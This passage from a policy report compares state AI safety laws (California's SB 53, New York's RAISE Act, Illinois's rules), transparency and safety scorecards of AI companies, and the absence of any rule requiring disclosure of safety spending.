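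OpenAI's longer list doesn't show that its agents are more dangerous, and the companies decide which incidents to include. Outside testers have found gaps in a developer's internal monitoring, so even a company that reports every incident it notices may miss some.

Voluntary reporting could also stop if it brings bad publicity. A legal duty to report, with a wider definition of an incident, would reduce this risk because less open companies would have to report too.

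### Two scorecards

Private groups also grade companies on what they disclose and how they manage risk. One of these scorecards is Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asks eight independent experts to grade companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. These are the results from the December 2025 edition of each, for the companies that appear in both:

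| Company | Transparency score out of 100 | Safety grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

In the safety index, no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

The two lists broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that the more open companies are safer. The experts rely heavily on published information, so a company that did excellent safety work in secret would also get a poor grade from them. Their grades involve more judgement than the transparency index, because they have to decide how much each indicator matters. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI.

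Both sets of results came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline. If the law works, companies' scores should rise more on the subjects it covers, such as risk assessments and the use of outside evaluators, than on others, such as training data. If scores rise equally on both, something other than the law is probably responsible.

### No rule reveals safety spending

Neither the accord nor any of the four sets of rules requires a developer to spend a particular amount on safety or to disclose what it spends. A regulator could read every required document and still not know whether a developer used 1% or 20% of its compute for safety research.

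Some provisions come close to making safety work visible. New York and Illinois charge large developers a small levy to cover the cost of administering their laws, but the money pays for regulators rather than research. The EU's code requires signatories to provide adequate resources for managing risk but doesn't specify how much is adequate. Steptoe explains that providers must also notify the AI Office when a model meets the criteria for the stricter duties. The notice gives the office some idea of how much compute was used in training, but not how much went to safety.

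SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". This would be a direct way to pay for a collective good. But even the group planning the cluster can start work only if the state funds that work, and the group must recommend where to find the rest of the money.

A developer's spending promise might be enforceable if it appears in the company's safety framework under SB 53. If OpenAI had put its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute in such a framework, California could have sued the company for breaking it. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk might also cover a false claim about its safety budget. Both possibilities give cautious developers a legal reason to leave spending figures out of their frameworks.

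New York could probably go further without a new law. Its AI office can consider extra reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, and it could use this power to ask companies what share of their compute and staff goes to safety. Companies would count too much work as safety, as they could under any such rule, but a common definition would let the office compare one year with the next. This would be a first step towards finding out whether each of the ten developers has contributed its 3.

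### Do the rules cost too much or conflict?

Companies and some officials worry about the burden of these laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version is closer to California's law.

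The cost looks small for the companies that have the full duties. The $5 million audit in the earlier example would cost a covered developer at most 1% of its annual revenue, since the laws count a company as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support is decent evidence that the burden is bearable, since they are among the companies that would have to pay for the audits. It doesn't prove that the rules are good, because large companies can afford paperwork more easily than future competitors can.

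A second complaint is that every state will write its own rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard". The IAPP reports that the White House has tried to limit such laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money.

So far the three states' laws conflict very little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical, although New York's text requires more detail. A developer could publish one framework for all three states. Incident deadlines differ, but a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit. The remaining extra work is mostly paperwork, such as registering every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

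The problem could get worse if 20 more states passed their own versions, particularly if they defined incidents differently. A single federal law would be simpler for companies and could cover developers in every state. California and New York can already accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, and a company could meet all of Illinois's requirements by following suitable federal ones, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

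Illinois will accept federal rules only if they include independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could override that condition by passing a weaker law that replaces the state laws. Developers would then have less paperwork, but the public would lose the only required yearly audit in the three laws, possibly before anyone had carried one out.
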